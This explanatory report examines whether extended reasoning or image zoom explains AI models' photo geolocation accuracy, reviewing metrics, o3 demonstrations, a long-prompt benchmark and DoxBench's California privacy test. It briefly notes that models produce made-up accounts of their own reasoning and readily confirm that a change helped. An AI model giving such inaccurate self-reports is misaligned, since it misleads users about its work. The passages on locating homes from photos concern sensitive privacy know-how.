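# Effect of extended reasoning and image zoom on photo geolocation by AI models

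## How photo geolocation is measured, and what could make it more accurate

Photo geolocation is the task of working out where a photo was taken from what it shows, without the GPS coordinates that a phone may store in the file. Journalists and investigators do it to check where a picture comes from, and players of the online game GeoGuessr do it with Google Street View images. Specialised programs have attempted it on a worldwide scale since 2008, and general-purpose AI models that accept images can now do it too. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model (a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers) that also crops and enlarges parts of a photo while it works. Other models have since worked the same way, and many of them locate photos better than earlier models did. However, the newer models differ from the older ones in several ways, so higher accuracy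 alone does not show which change caused the improvement.

### An ordinary street photo

Suppose someone takes a phone photo of a suburban street where cars drive on the left. It shows gum trees, a brick bungalow with a metal roof, a wooden power pole, a parked car with a small but visible number plate and, at the far end, a shop whose signboard is too small to read at normal size. These are all cues, meaning visible details that help narrow down the place. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 23 AI models in a Street View environment, divides cues into natural ones (vegetation, soil, terrain) and human-made ones (signage, road markings, architecture). It notes that a precise answer usually requires combining many cues, each ambiguous by itself. Gum trees, for example, suggest Australia, but they also grow in South Africa, where people drive on the left as well.

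A model could get better at placing this photo in four ways.

A model could be more accurate if it had more world knowledge, meaning what it learned in training about how places look. A model uses this knowledge to link the tree to Australia and the design of the number plate to a particular Australian state. World knowledge can make a system fairly accurate without any visible reasoning. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that turns a Street View panorama into numbers, picks a cell on a map of the world and then refines the guess by comparing the panorama with groups of training locations. The system writes no chain of thought, has no zoom and searches no websites, but its guesses were within 25 km of the correct place for 40% of 5,000 test locations.

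The model could have better fine perception, meaning that it reads small or faint details correctly, such as the plate and the signboard in the street photo. A zoom tool helps with this by cropping part of the image, enlarging it and giving it back to the model as a new image. If a system shrinks a photo from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 before the model receives it, lettering 40 pixels high arrives 10 pixels high, and a crop from the original restores it to 40. A model that accepts larger images would get the same benefit without a tool.

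The model could deliberate more, which means combining and weighing the cues and comparing candidate places in its chain of thought. For example, it could check Australia and South Africa against the roof, the pole and the plate, and drop the country that fits worse.

Finally, the model could use retrieval, which means looking up outside information through web search, map lookup or reverse image search (finding copies of a picture or similar ones). Once the model has read the shop's name, a map lookup may narrow its guess from the right city to the right street.

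In other visual tasks, shortening a model's reasoning seems to hurt perception less than deliberation. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports an experiment in which extra training on easy examples shrank a model's chain of thought to about 10 tokens (word fragments). Accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.6% on perception tasks and from 56.5% to 44.3% on reasoning tasks. The extra training changed the model as well as the length of its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shorter reasoning. Locating a photo also involves both kinds of task.

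Mao and colleagues make a related distinction between "knowing" and "looking". In their test, how well a model gave the coordinates of its starting point only weakly predicted how well it found objects out of view (rank correlation 0.39, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.69). GPT-5.4 came third on one set of coordinate tasks but tied for 18th on object finding. "Looking" in this test includes turning the camera and moving down the street, so it is a much broader skill than reading a small sign.

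### Distances, thresholds and scores

Nearly every measure of geolocation accuracy is based on the distance between the guess and the true location. The median error is the distance that half of the guesses fall within, and the mean error is the average distance. If nine out of ten guesses were 2 km off and one was 8,000 km off, the median error would be 2 km and the mean error about 802 km. According to *X Marks the Spot* (2026), the few guesses on the wrong continent dominate the mean, whereas the median describes the typical case.

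Median and mean error can move in opposite directions. When Haas and colleagues added the refinement step to PIGEON, its median error fell from 50.0 to 45.5 km, but its mean error rose from 251.9 to 255.1 km.

Threshold accuracy is the share of photos placed within a set distance of where they were taken. Researchers usually report it at 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, which correspond roughly to street, city, region, country and continent. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 564 m (1,850 feet), because California's privacy law treats a location known to within that distance as precise. Its test set, DoxBench, consists of 500 photos that the researchers took in California.

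The GeoGuessr score compresses the distance into points. Haas and colleagues recorded results from the game and found that on the world map the formula is approximately

score = 5000 × e^(−d / 1492.7)

where d is the miss in kilometres. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points. The table sets this score beside a simple logarithmic one, the base-10 logarithm of 20,000/d. (No two points on Earth lie much more than 20,000 km apart.)

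| Miss | GeoGuessr score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 | 4.6 |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 3.6 |
| 200 km | 4,373 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 | 1.0 |

In GeoGuessr, cutting a guess's error from 2,000 km to 200 km adds 3,064 points. Cutting it from 5 km to 0.5 km adds only 15, although that would narrow a search for a house from a district to a few blocks. The score changes appreciably only when the error changes by a good fraction of 1,492.7 km, the constant in the scoring formula. This is sensible for a game played on a world map, but it makes the score a poor test of whether a model benefits from reading a street sign, because a sign mostly helps after the model already has the right city.

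PIGEON's results show that the average score can miss gains in the share of very close guesses. The refinement step raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.32% to 4.84%, but the average score rose only from 4,522 to 4,531. A later change to the training raised the 1 km share again, to 5.36%, while the score fell slightly, to 4,525.

Scores from different maps are not comparable either, because the constant depends on the size of the map. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) uses 1,805 km for the world and 615 km for China. A guess that misses by 200 km therefore scores about 4,476 points on the world map and 3,612 on the China map.

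On a logarithmic score every tenfold improvement counts the same, wherever it happens. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, adopted such a score for Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, because its investigators care about the last few kilometres. Luo and colleagues built a more elaborate one called GLARE, which also takes in how often the model answers:

GLARE = 100 × [H + r × log₂(A / (π × median error × mean error))]

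Here r is the share of photos for which the model gives a usable location, A is the land area of the Earth, and H is a small term (at most 1) that depends only on r. For a model that answers 80% of the time, halving the median error adds 80 points, whether the median falls from 100 km to 50 km or from 1 km to 0.5 km. One weakness of logarithmic scores is that an improvement from 50 m to 5 m counts as much as one from 500 km to 50 km, even though the 45 m gain may be smaller than the uncertainty about where the photographer stood.

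### Photos the model declines to place

In that formula, r is the answer rate, the share of photos for which the model gives a usable location instead of refusing. DoxBench calls it the Verifiable Response Rate. The answer rate can distort every other measure, in different directions.

Luo and colleagues compute error distances only over the photos that a model answered, so a model that answers only easy photos will have a low median error. With one guess per photo, GPT-4o had the lowest median error of the 13 models they tested, 0.40 km, but it answered only 12.95% of the photos. GPT-4.1 had a median error of 6.07 km and answered 83.48%. Over all the photos, GPT-4.1 placed 13.84% within 564 m of the true location, and GPT-4o placed 6.03%.

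Turning on reasoning can change the share of photos a model answers. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 23.35% of the photos without reasoning and 9.47% with it. Its median error fell from 9.62 km to 1.00 km, but the share of all photos it placed within 564 m also fell, from 4.85% to 3.30%. The two medians cover different sets of photos, so comparing them gives very little information about how reasoning affected the error on any one photo.

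The GeoGuessr score has the opposite bias when a refusal counts as zero. A guess 2,000 km off still earns about 1,300 points, so a model scores lower by declining than by being badly wrong. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points on the 80 coordinate tasks that Mao and colleagues chose themselves. It averaged 4,324 on the tasks it answered, slightly above the 4,221 of GPT-5.4, which answered all 80. Mao and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between models' scores comes from whether they answer at all. They use the average over answered tasks only as a diagnostic, because the tasks it includes depend on which ones each model declines.

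The wording of the prompt also affects measured accuracy. In *LLMGeo* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the older model GPT-4V named the right country for 10.2% of 1,000 Street View images when the prompt simply asked for the country, and for 51.3% of the same images when the prompt required a guess. Google's Gemini scored 66.6% on the first prompt and 66.0% on the second. The gap between the two models therefore fell from about 56 percentage points to about 15 when both had to answer.

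A fair comparison therefore either compels an answer or reports the answer rate and compares the errors on photos that both settings answered.

### What else changes between an old model and a new one

Testing an old and a new model on the same photos controls for the difficulty of the photos, but not for other differences between the models. The new model has usually been trained on different data, and it may have a different vision encoder (the part that turns pixels into a form the language model can use), accept larger images, have tools that the old one lacked, or refuse more or less often.

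Some of these differences are large enough to hide an effect of reasoning. Without using a chain of thought, Haas and colleagues cut PIGEON's median error from 57.8 to 44.4 km by retraining its vision encoder on captions that stated the location, the climate, the side of the road people drive on and similar facts. In an earlier version of the system, replacing a single image with a four-image panorama, also without a chain of thought, cut the median error from 131.1 to 60.8 km.

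Tools can lower a model's score as well as raise it. Web search raised Kimi K2.5's score from 2,016 to 3,999 on the 42 championship rounds that Mao and colleagues took from professional GeoGuessr play. It also reduced that model's abstentions from 47 to 4 across both sets of coordinate tasks, so part of the gain came from answering more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the same search tool, scored zero on all 42 rounds. Mao and colleagues attribute such losses to models spending their limited steps on searching. Of 13 models, search helped 7 on the championship rounds and only 4 on the other set.

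Training a model to use a zoom tool may also improve its performance without the tool, which makes the effect of zooming harder to measure. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saved two models at many points during training and ran each saved version with and without the tool. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. In tool use, training mainly reduced the harm that came with having the tool, and did little to help the models use zoom to correct answers they got wrong without it. The six benchmarks test the reading of fine detail in images, not geolocation. Still, the result shows that we can't assume zooming is the reason a model that zooms does better.

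### Crossing reasoning with zoom

The design that would separate the causes uses one model and one set of photos and runs them four times, with reasoning on or off and zoom on or off. Search stays off throughout. World knowledge stays fixed because the model is the same, and retrieval drops out. Suppose the numbers of photos placed correctly, out of 100, came out like this (the figures are invented):

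| | Zoom off | Zoom on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 40 | 48 |
| Reasoning on | 44 | 60 |

Reasoning alone raises the number of photos the model gets right from 40 to 44, and zoom alone raises it from 40 to 48. With both, the model gets 60 right, which is 8 more than if the two gains simply added up. Those 8 are the interaction, the part of the total gain of 20 that appears only when both are on (60 − 44 − 48 + 40).

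An ordinary ablation, a test that removes one component of a system and leaves the rest unchanged, would miss this interaction. Removing zoom from the full system reduces the gain by 16 photos, and removing reasoning reduces it by 12. These add up to 28, more than the whole gain of 20, because both figures include the interaction. Zoom's share of the improvement therefore depends on the method. Removing zoom from the full system gives 80%, while adding zoom to a system with neither component gives 40%, or 8 of the 20 photos.

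A large interaction means that part of the gain can't be attributed to deliberation or perception alone. It could arise in at least two ways. The model may use its chain of thought to choose where to crop, for example by reasoning that a shop at the end of the street might display the suburb's name. Or the crop may reveal a cue that is useless until the model weighs it against others, such as half a word on a signboard that fits three towns.

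One more setting would help to tell these apart. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model the whole image and a ready-made crop of the relevant area. An experimenter could do the same for the 100 photos, with reasoning off. If the result rose from 48 to nearly 60, reasoning had mostly helped by choosing where to zoom. If it stayed near 48, the model needed to reason about the detail to make use of it.

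The zoom column also needs a control, because a zoom call gives the model extra steps. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of searching crowded images for small targets, lets the model request crops as usual but returns black rectangles or random regions instead. GPT-5.4 scored 31.2% with real crops, 8.3% with black rectangles and 23.7% with random regions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.0%, 12.0% and 25.7%. Extra steps alone therefore do not produce the gain. Random regions did beat having no tool, possibly because some of them included the target.

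Counting gains and losses separately, as Ma and colleagues do, is also useful. A net gain of 8 photos from zoom may consist of 12 that went from wrong to right and 4 that went from right to wrong. Those 4 may include photos for which the model never called the tool, because merely describing a tool in the prompt can change an answer.

Reasoning is often harder to switch off completely than zoom. *VisRes Bench* (2025), which tests general visual reasoning, compares the same models with thinking enabled and disabled and finds that thinking improves results throughout. For GPT-5, however, it compares high with low thinking, and the gap is small. The model still reasons somewhat at the low setting, so this comparison understates the effect of reasoning. Reasoning may also help a model recall facts that it would not have produced in a direct answer. If so, comparing results with reasoning on and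 off cannot separate better recall from better reasoning about the image.

A distance threshold can make reasoning and zoom appear to interact when they don't. Suppose a guess is 4 km off, and reasoning and zoom each divide the error by 2.5. Either alone reduces the error to 1.6 km, and both together reduce it to 0.64 km. With a 1 km threshold, the photo counts as correct only when both are on, which looks like an interaction, but on a logarithmic score the two contributions simply add. An apparent interaction could also be due to chance when the sample is only 100 photos. If the four runs were independent samples, an interaction of 8 photos would have a standard error of about 10 photos. Using the same photos in every run normally reduces the standard error, but an experimenter who wanted to be sure would need thousands of photos. With 5,000, the size of PIGEON's test set, the corresponding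 standard error is 1.4 percentage points.

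## OpenAI o3 on single photos, and a test of a long prompt

Within weeks of o3's release, people were posting their own photos with the model's surprisingly good guesses. Most of these early tests used one to ten photos, and the model had whatever tools ChatGPT gave it. The transcripts are a good record of how o3 works through a photo, but they are much weaker evidence of why it guesses well, because the tests used so few photos and had no controls.

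### How o3 crops a photo

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes both as the company's first models that work on images in their chain of thought, for example by cropping or rotating them.

When someone uploads a photo, the system shrinks it to fit a pixel limit, and the model sees the smaller version. The original file stays available in a workspace where the model can run Python code. If the model can't make out a detail, such as a number plate, it estimates where the detail is in the original and writes a line of code to crop a rectangle around it. The same size limits apply to the crop, and the model continues reasoning with both images.

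According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the system scales an image for o3 down until it fits in a square of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels. If the shorter side is still over 768 pixels, it scales the image down again until that side is 768. It doesn't enlarge small images. A phone photo of 4,032 × 3,024 pixels therefore becomes 2,048 × 1,536 and then 1,024 × 768, about a quarter of its original width. A shop sign 160 pixels wide in the original shrinks to 41 pixels. If the sign has eight letters, each letter is about five pixels wide, which is near the limit of legibility.

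| What o3 receives | Size after scaling | Width of the sign |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photo | 1,024 × 768 | 41 pixels |
| A crop of 2,016 × 1,512 pixels | 1,024 × 768 | 81 pixels |
| A crop of 900 × 600 pixels | 900 × 600 | 160 pixels |

Under OpenAI's formula, o3 uses 675 tokens for each of these three images, with 75 for the image and 150 for each of the four 512-pixel squares needed to cover it. For the smallest crop, those tokens represent less than a twentieth of the photo's area.

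Cropping can only recover detail that the uploaded file contains. With a 1,024 × 768 pixel screenshot, the model already receives every pixel before cropping. Newer models also gain less from cropping because they accept larger images. Under the default settings in the same documentation, the 160-pixel sign would reach GPT-5.4 at about 73 pixels and GPT-5.5 at about 146. GPT-6 Astra would receive the photo at full size, so a crop would give it no new pixels.

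OpenAI said in its announcement that thinking with images, without web browsing, led to significant gains on every perception benchmark it had run. It reported 95.7% on V*, a test of finding things in images. However, it was comparing o3 and o4-mini with its own earlier models, which differed in training as well as tools. The announcement gives no geolocation result. OpenAI also acknowledged that the models may make redundant tool calls, misread what they see even after a correct crop, and try different approaches on repeated attempts at the same problem, some of which lead to wrong answers.

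OpenAI has since removed o3 from ChatGPT, where most of the early testers used it. It also lists o3 as deprecated in the API, the interface through which other programs call the model. OpenAI gave notice on 11 June 2026 and scheduled the shutdown for 11 December 2026, after which these tests will be hard to repeat.

### A photo from El Granada

In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) gave o3 a photo he had taken from an outdoor bar in El Granada, a small town on the California coast. It showed a bit of road, a house with a white picket fence, two parked vehicles and some hills. He turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and asked the model to guess where the photo was taken.

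o3 began by claiming that it could not see images and would have to rely on metadata. It gave the resolution as 1024 × 768, which is what the scaling rule produces for a photo of this shape, though the original measured 3,456 × 4,608 pixels. It then described the scene correctly and suggested the central California coast, "perhaps Central Coast like Cambria or Morro Bay". A number plate might help, it added, but was hard to read.

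The model then wrote code to crop a 900 × 800 pixel area around the plate. If the scaling rule applied, the plate was at about 22% of its original size in the first image and could be at up to 96% in the crop. However, o3 displayed the crop through a plotting library, which may have shrunk it. From the crop, o3 concluded that the plate had the standard California design, with red characters on a white background. It named the right state, but standard California plates have blue characters, with only the state's name in red.

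The whole process took 6 minutes and 48 seconds, and o3 made about 25 crops. Its final answer was Cambria, about 200 miles (320 km) from El Granada. Its second guess, "Half Moon Bay–El Granada", was right.

The crop yielded a useful cue, since a California plate makes it very likely that the photo is from California. But o3 had already proposed California, and specifically Cambria, before it cropped anything. After 25 crops its first choice was still Cambria, so the crops did not reduce the error of its first guess, though they may have made it more confident or brought up El Granada as an alternative. Willison suspected that zooming in on a plate does matter, because the model sees the full photo at low resolution, but that the 25 crops were partly for show.

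Even the correct second guess is doubtful evidence, because Willison later found that ChatGPT had been giving o3 his rough location, Half Moon Bay, which is right beside El Granada. He then tried photos from rural Madagascar and from Buenos Aires, which he had saved as screenshots to remove the metadata, and found the answers convincing. So o3 didn't need his location to do well, though it may have helped with the first photo.

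Other models also came fairly close on the El Granada photo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no zoom, placed it in a small to mid-sized coastal town in California. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named a restaurant in Cayucos, just down the coast from o3's first guess of Cambria, so it missed by about the same distance.

### Five rounds against a GeoGuessr player

Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked Master I, played five rounds against o3 at the end of April 2025. According to Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 won narrowly. It was closer than Patterson in only two rounds, but by enough to finish with the higher total. It named all five countries correctly and twice came within a few hundred metres of the location. Patterson had a map on which to place his guesses and o3 did not, but o3 often took more than four minutes a round, while Patterson mostly took less than two.

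Many readers of the early demonstrations suspected that o3 was reading GPS coordinates stored in the files. To test this, Patterson put false coordinates into his images and reminded the model to read them with Python. In one case o3 read the coordinates, worked out that they pointed to suburban Bangkok, and rejected them because the photo showed coffee country in the Andes. Its guess was still close to the true place, so hidden coordinates could not have been the source of that guess.

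Readers then objected that o3 had been searching the web, which GeoGuessr's rules forbid. It had searched in two of the five rounds. In the Austrian round, it read a taxi firm's web address on a car's rear window, looked up the firm and found that it was based in the town of Dornbirn. Patterson said the search terms in the Irish round showed that o3 had already recognised the road. He reran both rounds with search turned off and reported nearly identical guesses.

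The rerun, a small test of o3 without search, suggests that the model did not need the lookup, even in Austria. It could still use the ".at" in the web address, the landscape, or something it had learned in training about the firm. However, two photos, each rerun once, are too few to show how much search helps in general.

Nobody reran the match without cropping, but Patterson, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, said o3 did a lot of unnecessary and repetitive cropping and was distracted by advertisements several times. He also found that most of what o3 wrote about signs and road lines was accurate or nearly so, and he thought its guesses came from those details.

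The images may also have been too easy to show the difference between a good player and a very good one. The blogger Scott Alexander tried Patterson's set and, with no training, could often get within 10 to 50 miles. About half of the images he looked at had place-name signs, including one welcoming visitors to Puerto Parra. When both players can read the town's name, the result may depend only on where in the town they place their pins.

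### Photos with very little in them

The journalist Kelsey Piper claimed that o3 had identified the exact location of a grey beach, Marina State Beach near Monterey, from a photo. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes how Alexander then tried to find the limits of this ability with a long prompt Piper had written. The first picture came from Google Street View, and the rest were old personal photos he had never put online. He took screenshots of all of them to remove the metadata and mirrored them to make matching with Street View harder.

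| Picture | True location | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region; about 180 km off when asked for a point |
| Rocks with a homemade flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| A college dorm room | Rohnert Park, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
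| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| A close-up of brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi |
| A suburban house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The two successes are hard to attribute to zoom. The photos of the plain and the rocks had no lettering to enlarge, except possibly on the flag of an imaginary country, which o3 did not recognise. The photo of the house had far more detail than the one of the plain, but o3 placed it in the wrong state. Knowledge of how places look, and reasoning from it, would explain these results better than zoom.

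The river picture is a rare case in which the chain of thought appears to have changed the answer. o3 first ranked the Mekong, the correct river, fourth because upstream dams now trap silt and the river has recently turned from brown to blue-green. Alexander asked again in a new window and added that the photo was from 2008, which undid that argument. o3 then ranked the Mekong first, although the exact spot it chose was more than a thousand miles off. This was only one photo, and o3 might have ranked the rivers differently on a second attempt even without the date.

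Readers who tried the same prompt had mixed results, which Alexander collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. The most thorough, Disordered Fermion, tested ten photos, each in a separate conversation. o3 placed four of them within about 3 km, two of those after a request to be more specific. Three guesses were off by more than 3,500 km, including a guess of Japan for a photo from central Illinois. The median error was roughly 250 km and the mean roughly 2,100 km. Fermion noticed that the good guesses were mostly of tourist destinations, and Alexander found this the best rule of thumb after looking through many other people's tests. o3's successes on Piper's beach and the trail to Everest fit this rule, as do its failures on a Michigan house and on streets in Siberia.

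If the model does better on popular places because it saw more pictures of them in training, its limit is world knowledge, and more thinking won't necessarily help. Another reader's attempt fits this. o3 took less than two minutes to place a mountain scene from Kyrgyzstan in Colorado. Told to try again, it took seven minutes and suggested Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Argentina, but nothing in Central Asia. The same reader gave it a photo of a French town square where a shop's name appeared twice, with different letters hidden each time. A person would have worked out the name at once. o3 spent over five minutes on it and needed more than fifteen to find the exact location, though the extra time did seem to help on that photo.

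The computer scientist Daniel Kang suggested another explanation for o3's skill. Geolocation tasks are easy to check automatically, so OpenAI had probably trained o3 on many of them. That training, rather than longer reasoning or zoom, would then explain why o3 is better at geolocation. Alexander countered with DeepGuessr, a public benchmark on which the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as the reasoning models. The top model was o1, a reasoning model from before OpenAI added cropping to the chain of thought, with o3 close behind. These rankings are hard to reconcile with either Kang's explanation or the idea that o3's skill depends on zoom.

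Piper's beach and the rocks in Nepal show that o3 can sometimes place a photo with no text and no landmark. A demonstration with a control, like Patterson's false coordinates, can also rule out a specific explanation for a specific guess. But single demonstrations can't show how often the model succeeds, because people are more likely to post a hit than a miss. If o3 places 40% of photos within 3 km, as it did for Fermion, someone who tries five photos has a 92% chance of at least one such hit. Single demonstrations also can't show which cause mattered unless the tester repeats them with that cause removed. The crops and the arguments in a transcript might have produced the guess or merely accompanied it.

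### The long prompt

Whenever o3 got a photo wrong, Piper asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the answer to her prompt, which grew to several pages. The prompt requires o3 to first list up to ten observations without interpreting them, and to zoom in on every street light and pole. o3 must then consider climate, terrain, buildings and culture separately, and draw up exactly five candidate regions, with the first and fifth at least 160 km apart. It must also say what evidence would disprove its leading guess, and argue for neighbouring places before it settles on one. The prompt includes a warning that o3's first guesses are "sticky".

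These are sensible instructions for a person, and they address faults that o3 had. In El Granada, for example, it stuck with the first town it thought of. Piper told Alexander that the prompt improved performance significantly, but neither compared the long prompt with a short one on the same photos.

At least one instruction could do harm. The prompt includes a formula for estimating latitude from the length of a shadow:

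latitude ≈ 90° − elevation of the sun + declination of the sun

The declination is the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead that day. The formula holds only at solar noon, when the sun is at its highest, but the prompt doesn't mention this. At 40° north on the spring equinox, the sun is about 33° above the horizon three hours after noon. The formula then gives a latitude of 57° north, which is off by 17 degrees, or about 1,900 km. The prompt tells the model to allow for an error of at most one degree.

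### Goedecke's benchmark

In 2026, Goedecke ran the comparison in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*. He collected 200 photos from Wikimedia Commons, iNaturalist (a site for wildlife observations) and Geograph Britain and Ireland. Nearly all were ordinary outdoor scenes, and 12 were indoors. He confirmed that the files held no location metadata, then ran o3 on all 200 twice, once with Piper's prompt and once with a plain prompt about a tenth as long. He also ran two newer OpenAI models with the plain prompt.

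| Model and prompt | Median error | Mean error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain prompt | 83 km | 441 km | 58 | 109 | 176 |
| o3, long prompt | 102 km | 482 km | 59 | 99 | 172 |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 163 km | 639 km | 26 | 74 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 157 km | 646 km | 39 | 77 | 161 |

The last three columns count photos out of 200. With the long prompt, o3 did slightly worse on most measures but placed one more photo within 25 km.

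Goedecke writes that the plain prompt "consistently guessed closer", but his results don't support so strong a claim. He gives no confidence intervals. A rough calculation from his totals, treating the two runs as independent samples, puts the long prompt's effect on the share of photos placed within 100 km between a loss of 15 percentage points and a gain of 5. At 25 km, the range is from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 9. Comparing the runs photo by photo would probably narrow both ranges. The benchmark makes a large benefit from the long prompt unlikely, but a small benefit or a small harm is still possible.

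Commenters worried that o3 might have seen these public photos in training. Goedecke replied that o3 would have done better if it had memorised the locations, and that the comparison between prompts would be useful even if it had. The second reply is stronger, because o3 could have partly memorised a photo's location and still made a middling guess. But if it had fully memorised many of the locations, any prompt would have had less room to help.

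He does not report the reasoning effort he set, the pixel size of the photos or whether o3 could crop them. If o3 had no crop tool, it could not follow the instruction to zoom in on every pole, and the benchmark tested only the parts of the prompt that concern deliberation. The prompt also requires the model to stop and ask the user before it searches the web. In an automated run with one question and one answer, nobody would reply, and the later steps might never happen.

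The null result doesn't show that reasoning is useless for geolocation, because o3 reasons before it answers whatever the prompt, and OpenAI offers no setting to turn this off. The experiment therefore compared reasoning under two prompts. With the long prompt, o3 thought for only about one second longer on average, although the longest run rose from about 5 minutes to 10. Perhaps o3 had already learned in training to list cues and compare candidates, so an instruction to do so added nothing. Luo and colleagues ran a different experiment on DoxBench, giving a step-by-step prompt to a model that otherwise answers straight away.

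Goedecke thinks the prompt earned its reputation because o3 was already good at the task, so people who used an elaborate prompt and got a good guess credited the prompt. He also distrusts the way Piper built it, because models readily produce made-up accounts of their own reasoning and tend to confirm that a change has helped.

The comparison with newer models shows that 200 photos are enough to detect a large difference. o3 placed 29% within 25 km and GPT-5.4 placed 13%, a gap of about four standard errors. Both newer models are also reasoning models, and by default they receive large photos at higher resolution than o3 does. If the photos were big enough for that to matter, the newer models received more detail but were still less accurate. Goedecke concludes that whatever made o3 good at this did not carry over to its successors. The reason could be specialised training of the kind Kang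 described. It could also be reasoning effort, which was not reported, if the newer models reasoned less than o3 before answering.

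## DoxBench: reasoning and non-reasoning models on the same photos

Unlike Goedecke's benchmark, DoxBench also covers models that answer without a long chain of thought, and it tests two Claude models with thinking off and on. Luo and colleagues called all the models through an API and gave them no tools in the main test. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of reasoning without zoom or search, which is the zoom-off column of the two-by-two design.

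### The photos, the prompt and the human baseline

The researchers took the photos with iPhones, on foot and from a car, in and around San Francisco, San Jose, Sacramento, Los Angeles, Irvine and San Diego. They staged more than 100 scenes with people posing, and deliberately included house numbers, number plates and other details that could reveal an address. Luo and colleagues count about 128 photos of a person in a public place, 187 of a home or its immediate surroundings with nobody in view, 140 of a person in such a private place, and 45 in which the location shows mainly in a reflection.

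The DoxBench paper first appeared in April 2025, and its full set of photos followed that August, the month GPT-5 came out. So the models tested had almost certainly not seen the photos in training. Goedecke couldn't be sure of this because his photos were public.

The researchers asked the models "Where is it?" and told them to return an address in a fixed format. They converted each address into coordinates and measured the distance to the position the phone had recorded. They counted a response as an answer only if it followed the format, so a low answer rate can reflect badly formatted replies as well as refusals.

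OpenAI's scaling would have shrunk a 12-megapixel iPhone photo to about a quarter of its width, and o3 had no crop tool in this test to recover the detail. As a result, o3 probably could not read some of the license plates and house numbers that the researchers had deliberately included.

Because all the photos come from a few Californian cities, the country and the region are rarely in doubt. Of the guesses that Luo and colleagues analysed, 99.0% of o3's and 98.8% of GPT-4.1's were in the right metropolitan area. The main difficulty is finding the right neighbourhood or street, and small signs should be most useful for that.

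Luo and colleagues also gave the photos to 268 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers had less than six months' experience of geolocation but could search the web. They answered 99.1% of the time, had a median error of 37 km and placed 6.0% of photos within 564 m. Several models placed more than twice that share within 564 m. Since the workers could also weigh cues and look things up, the models' lead probably comes more from knowledge of Californian streets than from deliberation. Many workers may also have spent little time on each photo.

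Luo and colleagues instead attribute the models' accuracy largely to "clue-based reasoning", their term for picking out subtle visual features and combining them with the model's "internal world knowledge" through reasoning. But the term covers fine perception, world knowledge and deliberation, so an improvement in any of the three would count as better clue-based reasoning.

### o3 against GPT-4.1

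The table lists the main results with one guess per photo, apart from those of the Claude models.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Answer rate | Median error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 84.53% | 4.63 km | 19.73% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 78.41% | 4.35 km | 17.40% |
| o3 | Yes | 80.80% | 5.46 km | 14.73% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 83.48% | 6.07 km | 13.84% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 53.79% | 7.04 km | 12.05% |
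| QvQ-Max | Yes | 66.74% | 24.02 km | 9.25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 88.77% | 30.86 km | 7.49% |
| GPT-4o | No | 12.95% | 0.40 km | 6.03% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 34.36% | 26.32 km | 3.52% |

Across all models tested, including Claude, the reasoning models placed an average of 11.6% of photos within 564 m, and the non-reasoning models 6.8%. But these averages mix models from different companies, of different sizes and with very different answer rates. o3 and GPT-4.1 are a better comparison. Both are from OpenAI, their version dates are two days apart in April 2025, and they answered about equally often. o3 ran at medium reasoning effort, while GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before it answers.

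o3 did slightly better on both accuracy measures. To judge how much better, it helps to convert the percentages into photos. They can't be shares of 500, since each photo would then count for exactly 0.2%. They do fit 448, with 66 photos within 564 m for o3 and 62 for GPT-4.1. The answer rates fit as well (362 and 374 photos), and so do the figures for o4-mini and GPT-4o. o3's lead is therefore four photos.

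If the two sets of guesses were independent samples, the difference of 0.9 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the true difference could be anything from 3.7 points in GPT-4.1's favour to 5.5 points in o3's. A photo-by-photo comparison would narrow this range, but probably not by enough to favour either model. For example, if both models placed the same 50 photos correctly, o3 would have placed 16 others correctly and GPT-4.1 would have placed 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

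The two models were just as close on the other measures. o3 found the right census tract (about the size of a neighbourhood) for 71 photos and GPT-4.1 for 64. They found the right census block (roughly a street) for 34 and 27 photos respectively. When the prompt asked for three candidate addresses instead of one, o3 placed 90 photos within 564 m and GPT-4.1 placed 87. o3 led on all three measures, but the results come from the same photos and largely from the same guesses, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one small lead. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher on GLARE, which also rewards answering often (1,647 against 1,629).

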